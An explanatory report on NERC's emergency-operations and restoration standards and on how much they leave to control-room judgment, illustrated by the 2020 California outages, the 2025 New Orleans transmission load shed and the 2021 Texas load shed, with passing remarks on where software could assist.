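# Human judgment in NERC's emergency operations and system restoration standards, and the place of algorithmic tools

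## Who acts in a grid emergency and what the three standards require

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a non-profit organization that writes operating rules for the high-voltage grid of the continental United States, Canada and the northern part of Baja California in Mexico. Its rules, called Reliability Standards, apply to the Bulk Electric System (BES), which is roughly the lines and substations at 100 kilovolts and above together with the larger power plants. Three of the standards cover the worst days. EOP-011 is for emergencies in which the grid still runs but operators may have to disconnect customers to keep it running. EOP-005 and EOP-006 are for the time after part of the grid has gone dark. (EOP stands for emergency preparedness and operations, and the last digit in a name such as EOP-011-4 is the version.)

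All three standards leave much to the judgment of people in control rooms. Software could make or suggest some of those judgments. The physics of the grid and the exact wording of the rules determine which ones.

### Why generation and demand must match

A power grid's wires store almost no energy, so power plants and batteries must supply what customers use, plus losses, at every instant. If they fall short, the missing energy comes from the generators' spinning rotors, which slow down. The rotors across an interconnection turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, so a shortage lowers the frequency everywhere below the normal 60 hertz, and a surplus raises it above 60.

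How fast the frequency moves at first depends on the size of the gap and on the mass that is spinning:

df/dt = f₀ × (generation − demand) / (2 × H × S)

Here f₀ is 60 hertz, S is the rated capacity of the machines on line, and H is their inertia constant, the number of seconds the energy in their rotors could supply full output. Suppose a grid with an H of 4 seconds suddenly loses generation equal to 2 percent of its rated capacity. Frequency starts to fall at 60 × 0.02 / 8, or 0.15 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would be 0.75 hertz low after five seconds, enough for automatic relays to start disconnecting customers.

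When grid frequency falls, turbine governors normally open their valves, batteries discharge, and motors slow down and draw a little less power. But this works only while there is spare capacity. Once that runs out, the only option left is to reduce demand.

Operators cannot let the frequency keep falling. Low frequency can damage turbine blades, so protective equipment disconnects the plant, which worsens the shortage and lowers the frequency toward the point where the next plant disconnects. If this continues, it causes a blackout, which takes a long time to reverse because most power plants need electricity from the grid to run the pumps and fans that start them. Deliberately cutting off 5 percent of demand restores the balance for the other 95 percent, and the customers who lost power can have it back within hours or take turns without it.

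Operators can tell from a frequency reading of 59.9 hertz that the interconnection as a whole is short of power, but not which area is short or which customers to disconnect. A line can also be close to overloading, or the voltage in one city close to collapse, while frequency is exactly 60 hertz. In those cases, cutting load helps only if operators cut it in the right place.

### Who does what

NERC's standards divide this work among several kinds of organization. The reliability coordinator has the widest view of a region's grid and the authority to direct the other organizations in it. The balancing authority keeps generation and demand equal within its area. The transmission operator runs an area's transmission lines and carries out load shedding and restoration there. The distribution provider owns the local circuits that serve homes and businesses.

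Suppose a balancing authority sees on a cold afternoon that it will not have enough generation for the evening peak. It warns its reliability coordinator, which can announce the shortage through an Energy Emergency Alert (EEA), which has three levels. If the shortage becomes severe enough, the transmission operators receive an instruction to shed a set number of megawatts. They choose which circuits to open, usually from lists drawn up long before, and in many places the distribution provider does the switching. One company may hold several of these roles. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), for example, is both reliability coordinator and balancing authority for most of Texas.

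NERC's glossary defines a System Operator as "an individual" at the control center of a balancing authority, transmission operator or reliability coordinator who operates the BES, or directs its operation, in real time. Under the current definition, a computer program cannot be a System Operator.

### How a standard becomes binding

NERC is a private corporation, but its rules have legal force in the United States under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005. Under that section, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified NERC as the national reliability organization in 2006. According to FERC's supporting statement for its emergency-operations rules, once FERC approves a standard, NERC can enforce it under FERC's oversight, or FERC can enforce it directly. Penalties can exceed a million dollars per violation per day.

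FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to produce one on a given subject, but it does not write the standard itself. In July 2026, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gave NERC until December 31 to submit rules for computational loads, the category that includes data centers.

Standards are slow to draft because the industry votes on them. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) gives the history of EOP-004-5, a fairly modest change to the rules for reporting disturbances. A committee opened the project in May 2023. The first draft won 32 percent approval in that year's ballot, short of the two-thirds it needed, and further drafts, comment periods and ballots followed. NERC's Board adopted the standard in June 2026, and FERC approved it in August.

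Canadian authorities make their own decisions about NERC's standards. British Columbia, for instance, made EOP-005-3 mandatory from October 2020, with the provincial utilities commission in charge of compliance.

### The three standards and their current versions

EOP-011-4, *Emergency Operations*, requires every transmission operator and balancing authority to keep a plan for emergencies. The transmission operator's plan must cover measures such as cancelling maintenance outages, rerouting power and, as a last resort, manual load shedding, in which an operator decides to disconnect firm load (demand that the utility must normally serve). The plan must also address which circuits are suitable for manual load shedding. The balancing authority's plan covers shortages of capacity or energy, with measures ranging from managing its generators and appealing to the public to having transmission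 operators shed load. The reliability coordinator reviews the plans, passes on warnings and declares alerts. Camacho's *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance* traces this version of the standard to the winter storm of February 2021, which led to the largest controlled load shed in U.S. history, and notes that NERC's compliance program currently singles out the standard for close monitoring.

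EOP-005-3, *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, applies when part of the BES has shut down and operators must rebuild it from Blackstart Resources, generating units that can start without power from the grid. It requires each transmission operator to have a restoration plan approved by its reliability coordinator. The plan identifies the units and the routes by which their power reaches the next plants. At least once every five years, the transmission operator must verify that the plan works by analyzing real events, running simulations or testing. It must also train its System Operators in restoration every year. Operators follow the plan until they no longer have to choose the next load to control frequency or voltage. Until then, they reconnect customers partly because the generators need load to supply.

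NERC's *System Restoration Coordination* (EOP-006-3) requires the reliability coordinator to keep a restoration plan for its whole area. The coordinator uses the plan when blackstart units begin to re-energize a blacked-out area, when its own area has separated from a neighboring coordinator's, or when an energized island has formed. It stops using the plan once all the transmission operators are connected to one another and its area is connected to all its neighbors. The coordinator must also read the neighboring coordinators' plans, report any conflict within 60 days and settle it within another 30.

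These are the versions in force in December 2026. The two restoration standards are the older ones: the Board adopted them in February 2017, NERC then petitioned FERC to approve them, and they took effect in the United States in April 2019. EOP-011-4 took effect on October 1, 2024, though not all of it at once. According to Coyne (2026), in *Standards Update*, a briefing from the regional body that monitors compliance in Texas, the provisions on manual load shedding already apply, but several others have a deadline of April 1, 2027:

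- the requirement that transmission operators' plans identify and prioritize critical natural gas facilities, and the related provision for balancing authorities' plans;
- the duty of distribution providers and transmission owners to have load shedding plans of their own when a transmission operator needs their help;
- parts of the rules on automatic load shedding, including the one on keeping it away from circuits that serve critical loads.

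This winter, an auditor can ask a utility how it keeps critical loads off its manual load shedding list, but cannot yet require the same explanation for the circuits on its automatic relays.

None of the three standards appears to have a replacement on the way. NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026), an August draft, lists nine projects NERC means to finish before it moves to a new drafting process in 2027, and thirteen that would need a new application under that process. None would revise EOP-005, EOP-006 or EOP-011. The closest are Canadian changes to the cold-weather standard, EOP-012, and an update to PRC-006, which governs automatic underfrequency load shedding. Coyne's list of standards with future effective dates also includes no successor to the three. Since EOP-004-5 took more than three years, the present texts will probably govern for some time.

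In the same draft plan, NERC expects most of its standards work over the next three years to concern computational loads, cloud technology, AI tools and the new drafting process. Work on computational loads is well advanced. NERC put drafts on interconnection, operating data and protection out for comment in August (*Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads*, 2026) and sent its proposal to FERC in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026). The plan also lists a project on third-party cloud services, but none with AI in its title.

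### Plans, Processes and Procedures

The standards use "plan" in the sense of NERC's glossary, which defines an Operating Plan as a document that identifies a group of activities that may be used to achieve some goal. It may contain Operating Procedures and Operating Processes. The glossary's example is a company's system restoration plan.

An Operating Procedure lists specific steps that people in specific positions should carry out in the order given, such as the switching steps for taking a particular line out of service. An Operating Process gives general steps toward a general goal and includes "steps with options that may be selected depending upon Real-time conditions." NERC's example is a guideline for controlling high voltage.

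The difference matters because NERC asks for Operating Processes, by that name, at three points in a restoration plan: reconnecting areas that the transmission operator has restored, restoring the loads that the system needs, and handing control back to the balancing authority. An Operating Process by definition leaves the operator something to choose, so the standard requires that choice at each of these points.

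However, the glossary definition of "Operating Process" does not strictly apply to EOP-011-4, which requires an Operating Plan that includes "processes" to prepare for and mitigate emergencies but does not call them "Operating Processes". A utility could write its load shedding instructions as a rigid sequence and still comply. In emergency operations, more of the discretion comes from how NERC worded the individual duties than from the definition.

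### Fixed duties, qualified duties and silence

Some duties are fixed. Under EOP-011-4, a reliability coordinator that receives notice of an emergency from a transmission operator or balancing authority must, within 30 minutes, notify the other transmission operators and balancing authorities in its area and the neighboring reliability coordinators. Anyone with the control room's phone log can check whether it met the deadline.

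Other requirements are binding but qualified. The transmission operator must be able to carry out manual load shedding in a timeframe "adequate" for mitigating the emergency. It must "minimize" the overlap between the circuits it would cut by hand and those that automatic relays would cut. It may use the relay circuits for manual shedding only "where warranted" by system conditions. Complying with these requirements means first deciding what the quoted words mean for a particular grid. That decision does not always fall to the operator on shift. A utility may write into its plan that "adequate" means ten minutes, in which case an engineer has made the judgment months earlier and the operator has a fixed limit to meet. If the plan only repeats the standard's wording, the operator has to make the judgment during the emergency.

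EOP-011-4 does not limit how long a household may stay without power while others keep theirs, and it does not require the utility to rotate outages. State regulators or the utility's own policy may set such rules. Where they have not, the person who writes the plan or the operator on duty decides.

### Reviewed plans and approved plans

The reliability coordinator reviews emergency plans under EOP-011-4 and approves restoration plans under EOP-005-3. Despite the different terms, the two processes are similar. Both have a 30-day limit, and in both the coordinator mainly checks whether a plan fits with the other plans in the area. Neither standard requires it to judge whether the plan is the best available or whether it treats customers fairly.

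A coordinator that finds a risk in an emergency plan reports it and sets a date for resubmission. The transmission operator or balancing authority must then address the risk, but the plan does not need the coordinator's approval. For restoration plans, NERC requires the coordinator to approve or disapprove, with reasons, and a transmission operator without an approved plan is in violation at the most severe of NERC's four levels. If a permanent change to the BES calls for a revision that would alter the operator's ability to carry out its restoration plan, the operator must also submit the revision for approval. It must do so before a planned change, or within 90 days of identifying an unplanned one.

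The standards also require more practice of restoration plans than of emergency plans. The reliability coordinator must hold two restoration drills, exercises or simulations each calendar year, and must ask every transmission operator in its plan to take part in one at least every two years. EOP-011-4 requires no drill of an emergency plan, even though operators shed load far more often than they restart a grid after a blackout.

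## Declaring an energy emergency and ordering load to be cut

Attachment 1 of EOP-011-4 contains the rules for announcing that an area is running short of energy. Only a reliability coordinator may issue an Energy Emergency Alert, either on its own initiative or at the request of the balancing authority that is short. The standard requires the coordinator to issue an alert when a balancing authority in its area has a potential or actual energy emergency. NERC's glossary defines an energy emergency as a condition in which the authority has exhausted its other options and can no longer meet its expected load obligations.

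An alert informs other operators and allows emergency measures, but it does not itself disconnect customers. Cutting load requires a separate order, and operators sometimes issue one without the other. California's grid operator declared its highest emergency stage on two evenings in August 2020 and cut load both times. A grid operator in the central United States declared the equivalent level in July 2026 without cutting load. In May 2025, another operator ordered about 600 megawatts of cuts in Louisiana with no energy alert in effect.

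### The three levels

At EEA 1, the balancing authority has committed all its available generation to firm load, firm sales and reserves, and "is concerned about sustaining its required Contingency Reserves". Those reserves are capacity held ready to cover the sudden loss of a large plant or line. The authority has stopped its non-firm sales, except those it can recall to meet its reserve needs.

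At EEA 2, the balancing authority can no longer meet its expected energy requirements and has put its emergency plan into effect, but it still has its minimum contingency reserve. From this level up, it must update the reliability coordinator at least every hour until the alert ends. The coordinator posts changes on the coordinators' shared website, passes them to its neighbors, and checks whether any transmission line out for maintenance could return to service to help.

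EEA 3 is headed "Firm Load interruption is imminent or in progress", but it lists a narrower circumstance, in which the authority cannot meet its minimum contingency reserve. Before requesting this level, the authority must use all available resources. Every generating unit that can start in time must be running, and the authority must have called on customers who have agreed to reduce their demand, as far as their contracts allow.

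The coordinator can declare whatever level is necessary, without going through the levels in order. If a large plant trips without warning, the balancing authority may not have had time to call on its customers, and so may not have met the conditions for requesting EEA 3. The coordinator can still declare it.

Some operators add their own stages. In the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in 15 states and Manitoba, a "Max Gen Alert" and a "Max Gen Warning" come before any NERC level. Step 1 of a "Max Gen Event" corresponds to EEA 1, according to *MISO Operating Procedures*, a summary by Entergy, a utility group in MISO's southern region.

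### Where the wording leaves room

An auditor can check afterwards whether every unit was committed at EEA 1, but not whether the operator was right to be "concerned". EEA 2 depends on what the balancing authority expected, and so on its forecast. The *August 2020 Heatwave Event Analysis Report* (2021) from WECC, which oversees reliability in the western interconnection, cites one balancing authority's estimate that a one-degree temperature error changes its forecast demand by 120 to 200 megawatts. Some temperature forecasts that week were nine degrees too low. An error that size would be 1,080 to 1,800 megawatts for that authority, about the output of one or two large power plants.

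The heading of EEA 3 uses the word "imminent" without specifying a number of minutes. During EEA 3, the reliability coordinator may consider raising the limits on power lines to bring in more energy, if the transmission operator whose equipment is affected agrees. The authority that is short of energy must first agree to take whatever action is needed, including load shedding, to mitigate any "undue risk" to the interconnection. Attachment 1 does not define how much risk is undue.

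The 2020 heat wave showed how hard that is to judge. According to WECC, a transmission operator in the Northwest studied whether its lines could carry more power south, concluded that they could, and raised the limit. The actual flows then exposed a problem the study had not revealed. The voltage angles at the two ends of the operator's system drifted so far apart that the interconnection could have become unstable and split, so the operator lowered the limit again.

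The minimum contingency reserve appears to be the only fixed number in Attachment 1, although it comes from other standards. Even so, WECC found that some balancing authorities disagreed about when they were allowed to use the reserve.

ERCOT, the Texas operator, attaches megawatts to the levels. Its triggers use a measure of reserves that can respond quickly:

| Level | Circumstance in Attachment 1 | ERCOT's reserve trigger |
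|---|---|---|
| EEA 1 | All generation committed; concern about sustaining reserves | Below 2,500 MW and not expected to recover within 30 minutes |
| EEA 2 | Expected energy requirements no longer met; minimum reserve still held | Below 2,000 MW and not expected to recover within 30 minutes |
| EEA 3 | Minimum reserve no longer met | Cannot be kept above 1,500 MW |

ERCOT orders controlled outages if reserves fall below 1,500 megawatts and it does not expect them to recover within 30 minutes. It can also order outages because of low frequency. With fixed thresholds, there is no need to argue over whether an operator was concerned enough, but someone still has to predict reserves for the next half hour. The reserve threshold also does not grow with demand, so it is 3 percent of a 50,000-megawatt load but less than 2 percent of an 80,000-megawatt one.

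### An example in which two operators disagree

A hypothetical balancing authority must keep at least 1,000 megawatts in contingency reserve because its largest plant produces that much. At 5 p.m., demand is 19,000 megawatts. Generation and firm imports could supply 20,150 megawatts, which leaves 1,150 spare. Every unit that can run is running.

The forecast for 6 p.m. is worse, with demand at 19,300 megawatts and supply down to 20,000 as solar output fades. That leaves 700 megawatts spare, 300 below the minimum. The authority can ask large customers to drop 400 megawatts, but their contracts limit how often it can ask. A neighbor has said it can probably sell 300 megawatts and will confirm by 5:30.

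One operator requests EEA 1 because the authority is serving all its demand, its reserve is intact, and the neighbor's 300 megawatts would exactly close the gap. She saves the customers' 400 megawatts for later in the week, when the heat may be worse. Her colleague would request EEA 2. He does not count the neighbor's unconfirmed sale, so he concludes that the authority can no longer meet its expected needs at 6 p.m. He would call on the customers now, which should leave 1,100 megawatts of reserve.

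They also read Attachment 1 differently. Forecast supply is 20,000 megawatts and forecast demand is 19,300, so she can argue that the authority still meets its "expected energy requirements". He counts the reserve as part of the requirement because the authority is not supposed to use it. The text supports both readings reasonably well.

Suppose his view prevails, but the neighbor sells nothing and customers reduce demand by only 240 megawatts. At 6 p.m. demand is 19,060 megawatts and the reserve is 940, which is 60 too low and puts the system in EEA 3. The operators can now cut 60 megawatts of firm load, or leave everyone connected and hope that no plant trips before demand falls later that evening. If the largest plant tripped, the reserve would cover all but 60 megawatts of the loss. With only 100 megawatts of reserve, the same trip would leave a shortfall of 900 megawatts. Both cases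 are EEA 3, but most people would want the operators to treat them differently.

### California, August 14 and 15, 2020

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) is the balancing authority for about 80 percent of the state's demand. It wrote the official account of its 2020 outages, the *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (CAISO, CPUC and CEC, 2020), with the state's utility regulator and energy commission. The outages came at the start of a heat wave across the whole West. August 15 was California's hottest August day since at least 1985, and August 14 was the third hottest.

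The western reserve rule required CAISO to hold contingency reserves of roughly 6 percent of load, about 2,800 megawatts at the August 14 peak. At the time, CAISO used its own three emergency stages. Stage 2 meant it could no longer meet its expected energy requirements, and Stage 3 meant it could not meet its minimum reserve and load interruption was imminent or in progress. These definitions use nearly the same words as EEA 2 and EEA 3.

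At 2:57 p.m. on August 14, a gas plant producing 475 megawatts failed, and CAISO used contingency reserves to replace it. At 3:25 it declared a Stage 2 emergency without first declaring Stage 1. CAISO was having trouble maintaining its reserves with generators alone, so it began to count 500 megawatts of firm load as reserves, which the three large utilities designated as load they could disconnect within ten minutes. At 5 p.m. CAISO called on about 800 megawatts of emergency demand response from customers who are paid to cut back.

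Demand had already peaked at 4:56, but solar output was falling faster than demand, so the demand that other plants had to meet kept rising until 6:51. By 6:30 CAISO had used all its demand response, and it arranged to count another 500 megawatts of firm load as reserve. At 6:38 it declared Stage 3 and ordered cuts to two 500-megawatt blocks of load. It had begun restoring power to customers by 7:40.

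The emergency developed faster the next day. Storm clouds reduced solar output by 1,900 megawatts between 2 and 3 p.m., and wind output fell by 1,200 megawatts between 5:12 and 6:12. A minute later, another gas plant reduced its output by 248 megawatts because the company that schedules it had sent it a wrong instruction. CAISO declared Stage 2 at 6:16 and Stage 3 at 6:28, and ordered about 500 megawatts of load cut. It cancelled the order twenty minutes later. FERC's *California Heat Events Inquiry Presentation* (2020) attributes the cancellation to a rise in wind output of more than 500 megawatts, about as much as CAISO had cut.

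The utilities shed more than CAISO ordered on both days:

| | August 14 | August 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by CAISO | 1,000 MW | 500 MW |
| Southern California Edison | 400 MW, 132,000 customers, 63 minutes | 200 MW, 70,000 customers, 8 minutes |
| Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) | 588 MW, 300,600 customers, about 150 minutes | 459 MW, 234,000 customers, about 90 minutes |
| San Diego Gas & Electric | 84 MW, 59,000 customers, 15 to 60 minutes | 39 MW, 17,000 customers, 15 to 60 minutes |
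| Total shed | 1,072 MW, 491,600 customers | 698 MW, 321,000 customers |

PG&E's outages lasted far longer than the emergencies because it had so little notice. Its procedure for rotating outages needed more than ten minutes' warning, which it did not get, so it used another procedure in which crews had to operate and later restore switches by hand. On August 15, its customers were without power for about an hour and a half, although the emergency lasted 20 minutes.

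This makes it hard to judge when to order cuts. If an operator waits until the last moment, the wind may pick up and make the cuts unnecessary. But waiting also leaves utilities too little time to use their better procedures, so any cuts last longer. On August 15, giving PG&E 15 minutes' warning would have meant alerting it at about 6:13, before CAISO had declared Stage 2.

### The causes, and whether the cuts were necessary

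CAISO, CPUC and CEC found no single root cause. They named three that worked together:

- The heat was a one-in-35-year event, while the state planned its supply for an average year's peak plus 15 percent.
- Planners had concentrated on the hour of highest demand, although with so much solar power on the system, the early evening had become harder to supply.
- Practices in the day-ahead market hid the shortage. Buyers scheduled less demand than they would need, and traders' purely financial bids, with no power plant behind them, made supply look less tight than it was.

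Equipment problems also contributed. Gas plants had 1,400 to 2,000 megawatts of forced outages, largely because of the heat, and a damaged line in the Northwest reduced imports by about 650 megawatts. The three agencies issued their final analysis on January 13, 2021, to confirm and supplement the first (CPUC, 2021). A California State Assembly background paper lists three main causes from the final analysis too, beginning with the unanticipated heat.

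The Clean Coalition, a group that promotes local renewable energy, disputed this in its webinar *What CAISO didn’t tell you about the August blackouts* (2021), which presented the lack of electricity as merely CAISO's allegation. According to the webinar's announcement, reprinted in Coastside Buzz's *Clean Coalition Presents* (2021), the final analysis sidestepped the key questions. The panel included Loretta Lynch, a former president of the state's utility commission.

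WECC's review supports that argument better than the announcement does. Six balancing authorities declared EEA 3 during the heat wave, and only CAISO cut firm load, though several others reported being one equipment failure away from doing so. WECC also found that operators read the western reserve rule differently. The rule let an authority fall below its minimum reserve for 60 minutes after "an event requiring the activation of Contingency Reserve", and some authorities were unsure whether they could use the reserve to cover a shortage during an energy emergency when no plant had just failed.

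A second part of the rule had required that at least half of the reserve be spinning, meaning that it came from generators already running and able to respond automatically. That requirement had been suspended since May 2017 for a field trial. One authority, which WECC does not name, told WECC that it was still following the old requirement. WECC warned that this could rule out other ways of meeting the reserve.

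CAISO said it had to cut load because it no longer had enough spinning reserve, and it could count customers ready to be disconnected only as non-spinning reserve. If no fixed share of reserves had to be spinning, the rule alone did not clearly force the cuts. But CAISO also had a physical reason to make them. If it had lost the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant or the direct-current line from the Northwest with too little spinning reserve, it would have had no adequate response in the first seconds, and disconnecting customers within ten minutes would have been too slow. Relays could then have cut far more load without anyone deciding to, and the disturbance could have spread across the West. The operators had to judge how likely that was in those two hours, and neither report gives a probability.

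In their letter to the governor, the heads of the three agencies said many Californians had "unnecessarily endured" the outages. They were accepting blame for poor planning, not faulting the operators on shift. The following days showed how much could still be done in advance to avoid cuts. After a declaration of emergency and public appeals, demand on August 17 to 19 was as much as 4,000 megawatts below the day-ahead forecasts, and CAISO ordered no more cuts.

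In 2022 CAISO replaced its three stages with NERC's EEA 1 to EEA 3 and added a preceding level, "EEA Watch", for when it expects a shortage. Its neighbors no longer have to translate one scale into the other during an emergency. Operators still have to decide whether to cut load at the highest level.

### An EEA 3 without outages, and a winter without planned blackouts

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) faced that decision on July 20, 2026, after several power plants had tripped unexpectedly during a heat wave, with demand at a record (McLaughlin, 2026, *Grid operator in US central states warns of potential rolling blackouts*). At about 6 p.m. Eastern time, SPP declared EEA 3 for its western territory and warned that it could order rolling blackouts. It lowered the alert a couple of hours later without ordering any.

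McLaughlin says the alert meant that the operator had used some or all of its operating reserves to serve demand. CAISO cut off customers in 2020 to restore its reserves, while SPP let its reserves run down and kept customers connected. The outcome does not show that SPP's operators judged better. If another large plant had tripped at 7 p.m., SPP's decision might have looked reckless, and CAISO's operators would probably have been criticized less if they had lost Diablo Canyon ten minutes after the cuts began.

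Operators also avoided planned blackouts during the bitter cold of early 2026. In September, FERC and NERC published a joint review of that winter's storms. *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) summarizes the review as finding that unplanned plant outages were sharply down and that better preparation and power transfers between regions played key roles. The improvement over earlier storms, including the one that led to the Texas load shed of February 2021, is encouraging, but much of it came before anyone had to choose an alert level.

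The middle level of the alert scale, EEA 2, is also meant to bring in transfers from other regions by alerting neighbors that an area needs energy. The neighbors can help only if they have energy to spare. In August 2020 the heat covered the whole West, and CAISO, which normally imported 6,000 to 7,000 megawatts on high-demand days, could import much less.

### Louisiana, May 25, 2025: an order without an energy alert

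In southeast Louisiana, the problem was delivering power. Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025) reported MISO's explanation that there was enough power elsewhere but no way to get it to metropolitan New Orleans. The area is a load pocket, meaning that few transmission lines lead into it. According to MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025), a presentation to the state regulator, a tornado in March had taken out one of four major lines. Four generating units were on planned outage and eight more were on forced outage, for a total of 6,521 megawatts.

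That afternoon, MISO's operators were concerned that losing one 500-kilovolt line would overload a 230-kilovolt line and could start a chain reaction. When a large line fails, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines. If this overloads one of them, it trips too, and its power shifts to the others. An Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit (IROL) is a limit beyond which such a failure could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading outages.

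Most coordinators calculate these limits in advance. MISO also has a procedure for finding them in real time, which Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025) describes. If MISO's software shows that one failure would load a line above 125 percent of its emergency rating, MISO tries to complete a further study within 15 minutes. If the study shows cascading outages with a loss of more than 1,000 megawatts, MISO declares a "Temporary IROL". If it cannot finish the study in time, it treats the situation as equally serious.

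MISO told the regulator that its study had identified such a limit. Entergy, which operates most of the local grid, says the study ended without a solution and that MISO declared the limit for that reason. The difference matters to anyone who wants software to make these decisions. A power-flow program may find no solution because voltages would collapse after the failure, or because the calculation itself did not work. MISO's procedure assumes voltages would collapse, which is cautious but can mean cutting power to a city because of a numerical problem.

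Entergy had expected to avoid load shedding. On May 22 it proposed switching lines to reroute power through the region, and MISO agreed. At 12:56 p.m. on the 25th, MISO still said that this "relieves the constraint entirely". At 3:59 it told Entergy that it was declaring a Transmission System Emergency, but asked for no action. At 4:20 (4:21 in MISO's account) it ordered Entergy to cut 500 megawatts, and at 4:30 it ordered Cleco, the neighboring utility, to cut 100. Entergy called at 4:25 to ask about the switching plan, and only then learned that MISO's models now showed it would not work because of voltage, although Entergy's own model still showed that it would. Entergy's model simplified its neighbors' grids, while MISO modeled them in full, and Entergy has since decided to add more of Cleco's equipment.

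The order required Entergy to cut a total of 500 megawatts in Slidell and New Orleans but named no lines or substations. Slidell is in Cleco's territory, so Entergy could not cut load there. Entergy's distribution center started cutting load at 4:33 and had cut 75 megawatts by 4:39, when the transmission operators decided it was going too slowly and took over, opening larger breakers. At 4:53 the projected overload fell below 125 percent. Entergy cut 458 megawatts in all. The Center Square's *MISO addresses New Orleans outage, defends decision* reported that nearly 100,000 people were without power. All of Entergy's customers had power again by 10:41 p.m.

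Entergy would like future orders to name substations and give a load shift factor for each, which is the reduction in flow on the endangered line for every megawatt cut there. If the factor is 0.4 at one substation and 0.1 at another, operators have to cut four times as much load at the second for the same relief. Cutting a megawatt helps about equally anywhere in the area during an energy shortage, but in a transmission emergency, an order that gives only a total and a city leaves out the most useful information. MISO has the fuller model, so it is in the best position to supply that information.

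The two organizations also disagree about the time limit. MISO told the regulator that NERC standards require corrective action within 30 minutes. Entergy took 33 minutes from the order, or 53 counting from MISO's finding at 4 p.m., and argues that the limit does not bind it when the coordinator declares an IROL on the spot. Entergy has an obvious interest in that reading, but NERC and its regional bodies had already asked for clearer guidance on such cases in a 2024 report. Entergy says it will try to meet the 30-minute limit anyway. The radio station KMEZ, reporting on a letter from MISO, puts the load shed directive at 4:02 p.m., which matches neither Entergy's timeline nor MISO's slides.

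MISO and Entergy also differ on how predictable the day was. MISO blamed high temperatures and higher-than-expected demand in its statement that afternoon, quoted by the American Public Power Association. Entergy found that temperatures had been close to the forecast and that forecast errors had played no part.

MISO was right not to call this an energy emergency, because the balancing authority as a whole was not short of energy. But Entergy's plan for warning the public depended on a signal from MISO, such as an EEA, and none came. Customers and officials were contacting Entergy before some of its communications staff knew about the outage. MISO says transmission emergencies happen very quickly and are not publicly declared. Entergy now plans to trigger warnings from its own control center, and MISO is reviewing which parts of its capacity-shortage procedures it could use in transmission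 emergencies. People in Louisiana had some reason to expect another load shed, because operators had cut load in the northwest of the state, in SPP's area, a month earlier on April 26 (SPP, 2025).

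## The Texas load shed of February 2021

Early on February 15, 2021, during Winter Storm Uri, ERCOT's operators began the largest deliberate load shed in U.S. history. According to FERC and NERC's joint inquiry report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

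The cold also covered SPP and MISO, to the north and east. They could import power from regions with milder weather and cut much less load. At one point their combined imports reached nearly 13,000 megawatts. The Texas grid is not synchronized with its neighbors and could import at most 1,220 megawatts through its direct-current links.

### The night of February 14 to 15

Demand reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts in the hour before 8 p.m. on Sunday, with every available plant running. ERCOT got through the peak, and at 9:58 p.m. it cancelled its warning of a reserve shortage. Plants then began to fail faster, and ERCOT lost another 6,000 megawatts over about three hours, more than half of it to freezing equipment.

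ERCOT most closely watched its responsive reserve, the capacity that reacts automatically when frequency falls. It required 2,300 megawatts, enough to cover the loss of a nuclear unit and the next largest unit together. At the time, its triggers for the three alert levels were 2,300, 1,750 and 1,430 megawatts, somewhat lower than today's.

Reserves fell below the first trigger at 12:09 a.m. At 12:15 ERCOT declared EEA 1 and called on 847 megawatts from customers who had contracted to reduce demand within 30 minutes. Generating units kept failing, and at 1:07 ERCOT declared EEA 2 and prepared to disconnect customers who sell their willingness to be disconnected as a reserve. These steps brought frequency back to 59.95 hertz by 1:16.

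Two minutes later a unit producing 133 megawatts tripped. The loss was about 0.2 percent of demand, but frequency dropped by 0.031 hertz within seconds because the generators still running had little output to spare. Reserves were down to 1,377 megawatts. At 1:20 ERCOT declared EEA 3 and ordered the first cut in firm load.

| Time | Frequency (Hz) | ERCOT's order | Total ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
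| 1:20 a.m. | 59.944 | Cut 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 | 59.820 | Cut 1,000 MW more | 2,000 MW |
| 1:50 | 59.496 | Cut 3,000 MW more | 5,000 MW |
| 1:55 | 59.306 | Cut 3,500 MW more | 8,500 MW |
| 2:00 | Rising (59.689 at 1:57) | Cut 2,000 MW more | 10,500 MW |
| By 2:30 | 60.062 | Restore 1,500 MW | 9,000 MW |

After the first order to cut load, frequency was back at 60 hertz by 1:26. But between 1:35 and 1:49, plants producing more than 3,200 megawatts tripped or ran down, and ERCOT ordered only another 1,000 megawatts of cuts. Frequency fell below 59.4 hertz at 1:51 and stayed there for four minutes and 23 seconds. It reached its lowest point, 59.304 hertz, at 1:54, though *Review of February 2021 Extreme Cold Weather Event* (Magness, 2021), by ERCOT's chief executive, gives 59.302.

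ERCOT began ordering load shed half an hour before frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, and by then the orders totaled 5,000 megawatts. Utility Dive was wrong to report that ERCOT began shedding load only after those four minutes at low frequency. The cuts took time to carry out, and plants were failing in the meantime. Seven more generators tripped or ran down between 1:57 and 2:01, removing another 1,165 megawatts of generation.

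By 2:09 frequency had risen to 60.094 hertz, slightly above the normal range, so for the moment ERCOT had cut a little more load than it needed to.

### How close the grid came to collapse

ERCOT's rules allowed plants to disconnect themselves if frequency stayed at or below 59.4 hertz for nine minutes. Operators raised it back above that level with four minutes and 37 seconds left. FERC and NERC estimate that about 17,000 megawatts would have disconnected at the nine-minute mark, more than a quarter of the generation still running.

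Automatic underfrequency load shedding (UFLS) would not necessarily have raised frequency before the plants' nine-minute timers ran out. Its first stage, which sheds 5 percent of load, was set to act at 59.3 hertz. Frequency could therefore stay between 59.3 and 59.4 hertz, as it did that night, with the timers running and almost none of the relays acting. About 276 megawatts of load did trip on relays whose setting was very close to the actual frequency. Raising frequency the rest of the way depended on operators ordering more cuts.

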